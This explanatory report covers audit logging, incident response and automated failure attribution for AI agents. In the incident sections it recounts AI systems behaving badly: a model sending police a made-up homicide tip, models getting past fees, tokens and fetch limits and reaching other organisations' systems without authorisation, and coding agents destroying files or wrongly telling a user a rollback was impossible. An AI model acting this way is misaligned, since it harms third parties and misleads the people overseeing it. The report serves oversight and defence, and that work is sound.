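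The team under review should still be able to read the evidence about its own system, since it may know of an innocent explanation. Outside auditors usually need much less than the full log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. This protection fails if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export of evidence, which would show who had looked at what.

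Deleting old data from a hash chain is awkward because removing an entry breaks the link to the next one. The system in *aiAuthZ* keeps sensitive content encrypted and chains only its hash and the decision. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content and leaves the rest, so the chain can still be verified. If each event's key is generated from a batch key, as in the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the company must also destroy or replace the batch key. Whether this satisfies the GDPR depends partly on what the remaining data reveals.

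Ojewale and colleagues ask how long to keep logs but don't recommend a period. The retailer could erase conversations after 90 days, as suggested earlier, and keep the hashes and the facts behind each decision for as long as a customer or vendor could bring a claim.

### Joining records across companies

The evidence about the refund agent is spread over three companies. The retailer has the order and the payment, the vendor may have the harness's log, and the model's provider may have the request that reached the model. Reid and colleagues call it a "broken attribution chain" when nobody can join such records. They propose that each company keep and sign its own part of the log, and that all use a shared system for identifying agents.

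Companies can link their logs without sharing everything in them. When the retailer passes a request to the vendor, it includes the hash of its log entry. The vendor records that hash in its own entry for the request, then sends back the hash of its entry. If either company later changes its entry, the other can show that the hashes no longer match. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a signed pointer to the entry's location and a few details that are safe to share, such as the model version.

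When one company's agent acts in another company's systems, the receiving company can also keep its own record. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design in which that record lists the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. The receiving company can use the hash to check any arguments the sending company later produces, but can't read the arguments from it. If the sending company has lost its copy, the receiving company may have to find the amount of a disputed payment somewhere else.

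*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the combined trail coherent. The operator is well placed to do this, but in the refund case it may be the vendor, which has an interest in the outcome. The retailer should therefore keep its own record of every tool call made with its credentials.

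A link is useful only if the other company still has the entry and will hand it over, so the contract should require it to keep and share entries. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the harder problem of how several companies can reach a joint verdict when none of them is allowed to see the complete record.

### When part of the record is missing

In another of Zhao's examples, the firm loses an hour of approval records while moving its storage, and nobody can tell whether a person approved an email sent in that hour. Zhao argues that an auditor should call this case undecidable rather than a violation, since the approval may have existed. The auditor should report the lost records as a separate failure.

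When a log is missing, records in other systems can sometimes supply the facts, as the order and payment dates do for the $480 refund, but analysis can't recover a fact that no surviving record contains.

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is the text the agents wrote, such as a report pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes a method for this situation called implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities with which its model chooses words, leaving a statistical pattern too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor with all the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key and looks for the points where the best match changes.

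In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent. These figures assume that the auditor has only the final text. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, scored between 74.4% and 84.2%. Two language models guessing from unmarked text scored below 33%.

In a harder test, a model had to identify which agent had caused a failure. The transcripts came from Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs with labels for the responsible agent and step. The model read each transcript using three procedures, and the ranges below cover all three.

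| Transcript | Correct agent, no tracing | Correct agent, with tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35.2–54.3% | 33.1–54.2% |
| Agent names removed | 0–4.2% | 21.5–24.5% |
| Boundaries between turns scrambled | 24.5–33.5% | 35.3–37.0% |

With the names removed, tracing restored about half of the model's accuracy on intact transcripts. It still chose the wrong agent in more than three quarters of cases and found the right step in at most 14.7%. Its results might help an investigator decide where to look first, but they are far too unreliable to justify blaming anyone.

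The method also requires every agent to mark its text as it writes, and a company that rents its model would probably need the provider's help to do this. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text cut token accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against people who try to remove or forge the marks, so a match could still mean that someone used an agent's key to frame it.

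Even a perfect match would identify only who wrote the words. It wouldn't show which tools the agent called, whether anyone approved the action, whether it followed policy or why the agent took it. For the $480 refund, a match could confirm that the retailer's agent wrote the message telling the customer the money was on its way, but nobody disputes that.

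## Who runs the response when an agent causes harm

When finance finds the $480 refund, the agent is still paying refunds under the old policy. Someone has to stop the agent before anyone works out why the error happened, and the people who could stop it belong to several teams. In most incident procedures, one person, the incident commander, decides what happens next and who does it, while others do the technical work. American fire services developed the role in the 1970s to coordinate crews from different agencies, and companies that run large websites later adopted it.

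At the retailer, the commander might be the platform engineer on call.

| Stage | Who decides | Task in the refund case | What can go wrong, and how it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Anyone who notices; here, finance | Report the refund and the order's age to the on-call engineer | Finance corrects the books and tells nobody; the error returns next month |
| 2. Declare | On-call platform engineer, who becomes commander | Open an incident and write down the time and the known facts | Staff debate how serious it is; wrong refunds continue meanwhile |
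| 3. Stop | Commander; on-call staff in payments, security or customer service may act first | Send refunds to a person | Queued refunds still go out; the payment service lists refunds made after the stop |
| 4. Revoke | Security | Cancel the agent's payment credential | A second token still works; a test request succeeds |
| 5. Preserve | Security | Copy the sessions, the queue and the document index; suspend automatic deletion | The platform team withdraws the old policy first; no copy shows what the model received |
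| 6. Assess | Head of payments | List every refund outside the window since the window changed | The list comes from the agent's log alone; its total differs from the payment service's |
| 7. Reverse or compensate | Customer-service operations manager; finance approves the total | Decide whether customers keep the money; pay valid refunds that the stop delayed | Staff chase customers for money the agent said was theirs; complaints rise |
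| 8. Notify | Commander, with legal | Tell the vendor and the customers whose refunds are late | Each team assumes another has written; the vendor hears from a customer |
| 9. Review | A manager outside the teams involved | Agree on a timeline; give each repair an owner and a date | The only action is "take more care"; repairs are still open months later |
| 10. Return to service | Named owner asks; payments and security approve | Test the agent with an outdated policy; restart with a low daily limit | The agent restarts before the repair; wrong refunds reappear |

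The stages overlap in practice. Stopping the agent and revoking its credential should happen within minutes of each other, starting with whichever is quicker.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Harm can go unnoticed by both the company that runs the agent and the people affected. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description"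 near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

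The tip and the notice were 81 days apart. A company should record separately how long it took to detect an incident and how long it then took to tell those affected. Better monitoring can shorten detection, but a long delay in notification means that somebody was slow to decide.

Anthropic published its account on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

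- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or a fee to reach data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's tool for fetching pages.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That is fair for the tip, but its impact was minimal because the police website labelled it as spam, not because of any control at Anthropic.

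Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The behaviour took several forms, so stopping only the test that produced the tip would have let the other forms continue. The condition for restoring access is also good because it depends on evidence rather than a date. But the suspension covers only evaluations, and Anthropic observed some of the behaviour during ordinary internal use.

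### Stopping everything the agent started

Suppose the retailer's engineer ends the process that runs the refund agent's loop. Refunds may still go out, for four reasons:

- The agent may have placed refunds in a queue, from which a separate program sends them to the payment service. That program is still running.
- The agent may have started sub-agents, which are further agents that handle parts of a task. They often run as separate processes, sometimes on other machines.
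- Many companies use software that restarts any program that crashes, and it may treat the engineer's stop as a crash.
- The payment token remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it.

The allowlist entry proposed for this agent limits the token to 15 minutes. A sub-agent with a copy could still pay out almost $7,500 in that time by issuing one refund of just under $500 every minute. Revoking the token may not help immediately, because some services check only its signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it.

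The surest first step is therefore to block the agent's refunds at the payment service, where all these routes meet. The engineer can then pause the queue, turn off automatic restarts, and stop the agent and its sub-agents while security revokes the token. Afterwards, someone should send a test request with the old token and watch the payment service for new refunds. The engineer should not empty the queue, because it contains evidence and refunds owed to customers.

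Stopping the agent can also interrupt an action halfway. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, it may pay again when it restarts. Before anyone releases the queue, finance should compare the payment service's records with the order system's.

Software can stop some actions faster than a person could. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when models aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But a classifier detects only the kinds of behaviour its developers chose, so this one probably wouldn't flag a polite refund under an old policy.

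### Saving the evidence before the repair

When an agent misbehaves, engineers often delete the session and start a new one. The session contains the conversation, tool results and any notes the agent saved. If the retailer's tracing software uses OpenTelemetry's defaults, which leave out content, deleting the session may destroy the only record of the 60-day policy as the model received it. A new session would also repeat the mistake, because the old policy would still be in the index.

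Withdrawing the old policy fixes the problem but also removes evidence, so security should first copy the index and keep the copies. Security should also suspend scheduled deletions and give the hash of each copy to someone outside the security and platform teams.

Saving evidence can conflict with stopping an agent quickly. Ending a process destroys whatever it held only in memory, whereas suspending it keeps that information but may take longer. If money is leaving the company, the commander should end the process even though evidence will be lost.

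### Finding out how far the harm went

The initial count of cases is usually too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

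Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. To move quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while assembling transcripts for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that search. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

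A company can reasonably run a fast, narrow search first and a slower, wider one afterward, provided it presents the first count as a minimum. Anthropic could run the second search only because it still had transcripts from January.

The retailer has an easier task because its order and payment systems record every refund independently of the agent. The head of payments can ask for all refunds made on orders more than 30 days old since the window changed. If there are 212, averaging $90, the incident has cost $19,080, not $480.

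### Recovery and the Swedish television season

On October 14, 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the entire edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due to start on the Swedish channel TV4 in November. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the newspaper's sources said that the production company had given an agent access to the server and that hundreds of days of work were gone. TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

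The story about the agent appears to be wrong. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, soon denied that an agent had acted independently and attributed the deletion to the "human factor". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that her statement left open whether AI was used at all. TV4 then investigated and found human error with no AI involved, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. This is the broadcaster's own finding, but it deserves more weight than the anonymous claim. The episode shows why it is better to declare an incident by its effect, such as "the edited season is missing", and leave the cause blank until someone has investigated.

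Recovery would have been just as hard if an agent had deleted the files. Lindqvist said the main problem was that the production company's backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, so the company can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. Restoring a working backup might have taken only hours. Companies can test a backup by restoring from it, as DataTalks.Club now does every day.

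The company must also keep backups from before the harm began. If an agent has been corrupting records for 60 days and the company keeps only 30 days of backups, every copy contains damaged records. Even if an older copy exists, restoring the whole database from it would erase the valid orders placed since, so staff often have to repair individual records.

Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, borrows four safeguards from databases and file systems:

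- a journal that records each operation before it runs
- versioned data, so that staff can return to an earlier state
- append-only logs, in which a correction is a new entry and the old one stays
- read-only backups.

A company has to set these up before the agent starts work, and keep the backups out of the agent's reach.

The agent that did the damage should not be in charge of repairing it. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, failed to create a folder but carried on as though it existed. It moved a user's files there one by one, which destroyed them, and could not restore them when the user asked. In the Replit case, the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. These are only two cases, but in both the agent was wrong about the state of the system, and a repair based on the same mistake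 could make things worse.

Nobody can make a recipient unread an email, as Vanlightly notes, and Anthropic could only tell the police to disregard its false tip. Notification is therefore most of the remedy for a wrong message, and the commander should notify the recipient as soon as the facts are clear instead of waiting for stage 8. Legal separately decides whether the company must also report the incident to an authority.

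The $480 is somewhere in between. The retailer could ask for it back, but the customer asked honestly and the agent approved the request. Recovering 212 refunds that average $90 might use up staff time and goodwill worth more than the money recovered. The retailer should probably let the customers keep the money and record the loss against the incident, so that managers see its true cost when they decide what to repair.

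### Security, reliability engineers or the business

Security teams are used to preserving evidence and revoking credentials, and they should lead the response whenever an attacker may be involved, as in the Binance theft. But they know less about refunds, and may keep a harmless agent switched off for days because the delay has little effect on them.

Site reliability engineers, who keep a company's live systems running, know about the queues, restarts and sub-agents that have to be dealt with when stopping an agent, and one of them is usually on call at night. Their instinct is to restore service quickly, which can mean deleting the faulty session. They may also be slow to notice a problem that causes no technical error, because an agent that responds quickly but pays the wrong refunds looks healthy on their dashboards.

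The business owner can tell a wrong refund from a right one and knows what customers will accept. But this person often has the most to lose if the agent is stopped, and would be approving their own project if they kept it running. Also, few customer-service managers are on call overnight.

Reliability engineers are the best default choice to run the response, but security should take over at the first sign of an intrusion or a stolen credential. The business owner should advise the commander throughout and decide what to offer customers. At the retailer, the engineer on call belongs to the platform team, whose index is a suspected cause. That matters little while the task is to stop payments, but it is why security holds the evidence and an outsider leads the review.

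### One commander, and the cost of a wrong stop

The commander should have standing authority to stop any agent in the company, including one that a senior executive sponsors. An agent's actions cross team boundaries, so several people may each control one switch and wait for the others to act. A commander who has to find the right executive first also can't say how long a stop will take. Most respondents to the ISACA survey could not say how long one would take either.

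The main objection is that a commander will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. Stopping an agent is worthwhile if p × L > C, where p is the probability that the agent is doing harm, L is the loss the stop would prevent, and C is the loss the stop would cause.

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and pays 10,000 refunds a month. A person takes ten minutes to handle a conversation or a refund and costs $30 an hour. The commander suspects that the agent is out of control and paying out almost $500 a minute, or $60,000 in two hours.

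| Two-hour stop | Work that passes to people | Cost | Worth making if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds only | 28 refunds | $140 | 0.2% |
| The whole agent | 1,667 conversations | $8,300 | 14% |

The commander should suspend refunds on a slight suspicion but needs better grounds to stop the whole agent. Stopping it would create 278 hours of work in two hours. Keeping up would take 139 people, so most customers would have to wait.

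The stale policy causes damage much more slowly. If one refund in 20 breaks the 30-day rule and the average wrong refund is $100, two hours of errors cost about $140, the same as stopping all refunds. The commander can reduce the loss by holding only refunds on orders more than 30 days old. The platform team should build such partial stops in advance so that nobody has to write a new rule during an incident.

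Stopping an agent can be dangerous. For example, stopping one halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and the new copy incomplete. The agent's owner should write down beforehand at which points it is safe to stop the agent and what to do at the others.

The power to stop every agent would also be useful to an attacker, so the commander's credential should be able to stop agents but not start or change them. Restarting agents should require the two approvals in the table. If a stop made in good faith turns out to be unnecessary, the company should treat the losses like those from a false fire alarm. If it punishes the commander, the next one will wait to be certain before stopping any agents.

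### Blameless review

TV4 attributed the deletion to human error, but that doesn't explain why one mistake could delete the whole season or why nobody knew that the backup had failed. A blameless review, which doesn't decide on punishment, is designed to address those questions. The participants assume that people acted sensibly on what they knew, reconstruct what each person saw at the time, and look for conditions to change.

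The person who made a mistake often knows the most about how it happened, and will say less if they could lose their job over it. Blame also tends to produce small fixes. In the Philadelphia case, blaming whoever wrote the test instructions could get a ban on submitting forms added, but the next set of instructions would omit something else. Asking why the instructions were the only safeguard between the model and a police website leads to a control outside the model.

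Critics object that this lets people escape responsibility, and it can if "blameless" comes to mean that nobody has to do anything. A review should name the people who made each decision and give every repair an owner and a deadline. At the retailer, the head of customer policy would not lose their job over the old document, but would have to make sure that a new refund window also replaces the old one in the index. If the deadline passes and the error returns, the owner has failed to do something they knew was their duty, and their manager can deal with that in the usual way.

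The protection should also exclude some conduct from the start. If someone alters a log, hides an incident or deliberately bypasses an approval, the company should refer the matter to a separate disciplinary process. The review can still examine why it was possible to alter the log.

The protection is harder to apply to suppliers. It exists so that individuals will speak openly, and it shouldn't cancel a company's contractual obligations. The retailer can invite the vendor's engineers to help establish the timeline and still claim the $19,080 if the vendor promised that retrieval would return only current documents. But the vendor's lawyers know this and may tell its engineers to say little. The retailer should therefore secure a contractual right to the vendor's records, so that it doesn't depend on what the vendor volunteers after an incident.

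## Locating the failing step in a trace

Once the agent has stopped and security has copied the evidence, the review can establish where the run went wrong. An engineer can read the eight steps of the $480 refund in a few minutes, but many traces are longer and there may be hundreds to read. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that its annotators took about 22 minutes to diagnose each failed run. At that rate, one person would need about 78 hours to diagnose all 212 wrong refunds. A company can give this work to a judge, a model that reads a trace and names the failing step or component. On the most widely used test, the best judges find the exact step about half the time.

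### A formal test for the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error in a failed run. Let τ be a run in which one agent acts at each step, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent i makes a mistake at step t, let τ′ be the run in which a correct action replaces the mistake, the earlier steps stay the same, and the later steps follow from the correction. The decisive error is the earliest mistake for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

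In the refund case, correcting the retrieval at step 3 would have stopped the payment. So would having the validator check the current policy at step 5, or having the gate check the order's age at step 6. The rule selects step 3 whether or not the later steps count as mistakes, but the validator's owner may still have to answer for the missed error.

The test is harder to apply when a run contains two independent errors. Suppose retrieval returned the old policy and the model misread the order as 25 days old. Correcting only the policy would not stop the refund, because 25 days is within the new 30-day window. Correcting only the age would not stop it either, because 45 days is within the old 60-day window. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the steps after a correction also go right, which makes retrieval the decisive error. An engineer who reruns the agent from the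 corrected step does not make this assumption and might find that the refund still goes out.

### How people labelled the failures in Who&When

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, each for a single question. Each contributed one run of 5 to 10 steps. The remaining 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose agents browse the web and work with files. Some of its runs have 130 steps.

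Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes a run. If an agent failed to find a fact online, for example, they had to visit the website to see whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, which they settled by discussion.

The experts' instructions were looser than the formula. Each expert chose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then chose that agent's first mistake, which may not be the earliest decisive error in the run. They had to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. A judge can therefore reasonably disagree with a label. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which proposes a method that needs no step labels, calls such labels costly and often ambiguous.

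### Three ways to use a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three basic procedures:

- **Whole-trace reading.** The judge receives the task and the complete trace, and names the agent and the step in one answer.
- **Step-by-step reading.** The judge receives one more step at a time, along with everything before it, and decides whether the newest step contains an error. The search ends at the first step it flags.
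- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the trace contains the error. It then does the same with that half, and continues until one step is left.

In the best 2025 results with GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole trace identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time. The exact step was harder to find, and the best method, reading step by step, identified it 14.2% of the time. On the short runs, whole-trace reading found the step less often than a random guess would have.

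These scores are now out of date, but the differences in cost still matter. The table covers only the long Magentic-One runs.

| Procedure | Tokens per run | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace reading | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step reading | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Whole-trace reading to choose the agent, then step-by-step reading of that agent's steps | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

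Step-by-step reading takes a lot of computation because the judge rereads the early steps each time. It also becomes less accurate on longer runs, since one false alarm ends the search. A judge that wrongly flags one correct step in 20 has only a 23% chance of reaching step 30. Binary search can't return to a half that the judge has rejected. In a run of 128 steps, the judge makes seven choices, and if each is right 90% of the time, it ends at the correct step in only 48% of runs.

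A judge reading the refund trace step by step has no reason to stop at step 3 if it isn't given the current policy, because the retrieved document looks ordinary. It could stop there if the audit record marks the document as superseded.

### AgentRx: checking each step against rules

AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues developed mostly at Microsoft, gives the judge a list of broken rules to work from. It produces the list and the diagnosis in six stages:

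1. A converter puts the logs into a common format.
2. A model writes general rules based on the tools' descriptions and on the company's policy, if the company supplies one.
3. At each step, the model adds rules that follow from the task and from what has happened so far.
4. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. Ordinary code runs tests on exact values, and a model runs tests that depend on meaning.
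5. The system lists every violation, with the step and the evidence.
6. A judge reads the trace and the list, and chooses the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. It can overrule a violation if the rest of the trace points elsewhere.

In one retail run, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a rule that this number must match the tool's response, counted the options in the response, and recorded the mismatch as a specific contradiction for the judge to consider.

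For the $480 refund, if the retailer supplies the current policy at stage 2, the model can write a rule that the retrieved refund window must be 30 days, and step 3 breaks that rule. If the retailer supplies only the trace, the model may base its rules on the 60-day policy, and every step would pass.

Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover, which is slightly different from the step in the Who&When definition. In one Who&When run, the label marks step 3 as the failure, because a browsing agent could not open some documents there. But the system recovered by passing the job to a file-reading agent. That agent saved a file in one place and later tried to read it from a path that did not exist. Barke and colleagues chose this later error, at step 33.

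They tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs, with GPT-5 as the model.

| Runs | Median steps | Exact step, plain judge | Exact step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 in simulated retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| 42 of an agent system for cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 44 of Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| 45 from other collections of failures | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The last column gives the best of several AgentRx settings for each group, which probably overstates the system's performance a little. The gain is largest in retail, the only one of the three main groups with a written policy to derive rules from. The method is therefore better suited to a company whose agent follows written rules on refunds or access than to one whose agent does open-ended research.

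The test on cloud incidents comes closest to measuring how this kind of tool performs in company use. Its runs came from Flash, an agent system that follows troubleshooting guides to diagnose recurring problems in live cloud services. The median run has only three steps, so a random guess would often be right, which makes the 82.5% less impressive. The gain over the plain judge was about one run in 42, and Barke and colleagues got it by giving the judge a checklist of failure types, without the list of broken rules.

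A true violation can still mislead the judge if it is only a symptom. In one run, the coordinating agent planned its next steps on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. AgentRx's evidence concentrated on a content-policy block at step 51, so the judge wrongly attributed the failure to the block.

The cheaper form of AgentRx, which writes all the rules at once, costs $0.18 a run, compared with $0.05 for the plain judge. Running it on 212 refunds would cost about $38, far less than 78 hours of an engineer's time.

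### DeFA: following an error through the run

A rule check can show that a step is wrong without showing whether the error began there. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, address this with a system that maps which steps used which earlier results. DeFA, which they published in October, works as follows:

1. A model works out the conventions of the log, and a program uses them to link each tool request to its result and each delegated task to the work done on it.
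2. The model adds a link wherever a later step used an earlier value, conclusion or instruction. Together, these links form a graph of the run.
3. The model examines every step and lists the suspicious ones.
4. For each suspicious step, it traces where the error came from and whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected it. This produces a second graph, which can include steps that looked harmless at stage 3.
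5. A judge compares the possible causes. For each one, it considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether doing so would have turned the failure into a success.

DeFA divides long traces into segments. The model reads one segment in full with summaries of the others, so it can recognise an error whose effects appear much later. Stage 5 applies the test for a decisive error, but the judge only estimates what would have happened, because nothing is rerun.

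Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with a Who&When run in which the agents had to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table for one of the rankings. At step 16, an assistant compared the rankings. At step 19, the system reported five shared films, but the correct answer was six.

The wrong number first appears as a final answer at step 19, but that step only repeated the result of step 16. DeFA's second graph links steps 12, 16 and 19, so the judge can compare what each step received with what it produced. The table from step 12 was correct, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, the assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten. The judge therefore chose step 16, which matches the label.

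In the refund case, the same comparison would rule out step 4 and trace the failure to step 3, if the judge had the current policy, as it does in AgentRx.

Much of DeFA's accuracy comes from the links between steps. When Deng and colleagues gave the final judge the same candidate steps without the links along which errors spread, exact accuracy with the model GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The earlier stages also limit accuracy, because in about one run in six the correct step never reached the final judge.

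### Results with recent models

Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods on all 184 Who&When runs, using the same three models for each method. The table shows how often each method found the exact failing step.

| Method | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace reading | 17.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Step-by-step reading | 27.2% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
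| AgentRx | 38.6% | 35.9% | 39.7% |
| Best of three other methods | 43.5% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 48.9% | 50.0% |

DeFA also named the right agent most often, in 68.5% to 72.3% of runs, compared with about 62% for whole-trace reading. It makes almost nine model calls per run. It scores much higher, up to 80.3%, on a successor to Who&When that uses planted errors, but these may be easier to find than natural ones.

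Whole-trace reading is closer to DeFA than the table suggests. With GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. It came within three steps in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it did slightly better than DeFA on this three-step measure. Three steps is a wide margin when most runs have ten steps or fewer, but an engineer who reads the steps around the suggested one would still often find the error with either method.

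Some of the near misses may be counting errors, since the original Who&When prompt leaves the judge to count the steps. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, gave the judge the correct answer to the task and a file in which every step was numbered. Reading the whole trace, GPT-5.5 then found the exact step in 51.6% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 37.3%. These results aren't directly comparable with DeFA's, because the models differ and the test left out the long runs. But numbering the steps takes almost no work, so a company should try it before adopting a more elaborate system.

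Newer models also do fairly well with simple prompts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The models found the exact failing step in 42.9% to 52.4% of short runs and 25.0% to 39.3% of long ones. The percentages for long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 such runs. If so, the best and worst models differ by four runs.

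Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. A simple classifier trained on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 found the step in 47.6% of short runs, while prompting the same model found it in 14.3% at best. To use this approach, a company would need access to the model's activations, as well as labelled failures to train the classifier.

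More structure does not always help. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a system that also turns the run into a graph and checks its steps against rules. With GPT-5.1, it did about as well as step-by-step reading on Who&When, scoring 25.4% on the short runs. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope selects the failure that best explains the outcome. It often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as a verification or the submission of the answer.

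A company should therefore decide which step it wants to find before it compares tools. The retailer needs to know where the error entered the run in order to repair the refund agent, but it may be more interested in the last point where the payment could have been stopped if it is deciding where another check would help.

### Long traces and evidence outside them

Accuracy falls sharply on long runs, where engineers need the most help. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130.

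One reason is that judges settle on a plausible cause before they have read everything. Raj and colleagues tested a remedy on 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. After the judge gave its first answer, they told it to challenge that answer and open the files it had not read. With Claude Opus 4.8, the score (from 0 to 1) for naming the type of root cause rose from 0.471 to 0.608 over four rounds. Simply telling the judge to reconsider raised it to 0.479.

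The same instructions lowered accuracy on short traces, where the judge had already read everything. GPT-5.5 fell from 51.6% to 43.7% on the short Who&When runs, probably because the repeated challenges led it to abandon correct answers. On another set of long traces, a majority vote of four separate diagnoses was worse than a single diagnosis and cost about four times as much. A second round is therefore worth paying for only if the judge still has evidence to read.

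Some of that evidence is outside the trace. In one of Raj and colleagues' examples, an agent had to schedule an event, email a friend and act on the reply. No reply arrived, and the judge first blamed the agent because the trace seemed to show that it had given up after about three seconds. The judge then opened the configuration file and console log, which showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time allowed and that the test environment had never produced a reply. With this evidence, the judge correctly attributed the failure to the environment.

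For the refund, the equivalent evidence is the history of the document index. The trace can show that step 3 returned a 60-day policy, but the index's history shows when the new policy took effect and that the old one stayed searchable. The retailer should give the judge the trace, the index's history and the current refund policy.

Human investigators also need several passes through a large record. After an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators analysed more than 70,000 agent messages and files. According to Raj and colleagues, the investigators found evidence on each pass that they had missed earlier.

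### Narrowing the search without assigning blame

A judge that is right half the time can save an engineer a lot of work. Suppose reading a run in full takes 27 minutes and checking one suggested step takes three. If the engineer checks the suggestion first and reads the whole run only when it is wrong, the average falls to 16.5 minutes, or 27.5 hours instead of 45 for 100 failures. At DeFA's 17.2% accuracy on the longest runs, the total is about 42 hours. The saving also depends on the engineer recognising a wrong suggestion, which is harder when the judge's explanation is plausible.

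The same accuracy is far too low for assigning blame. If each agent belonged to a different team, and a manager blamed every failure on the team whose agent DeFA identified, the wrong team would be blamed for about 30 failures in 100. If the manager also used the step DeFA identified to decide which component to repair, about half the repairs would start in the wrong place.

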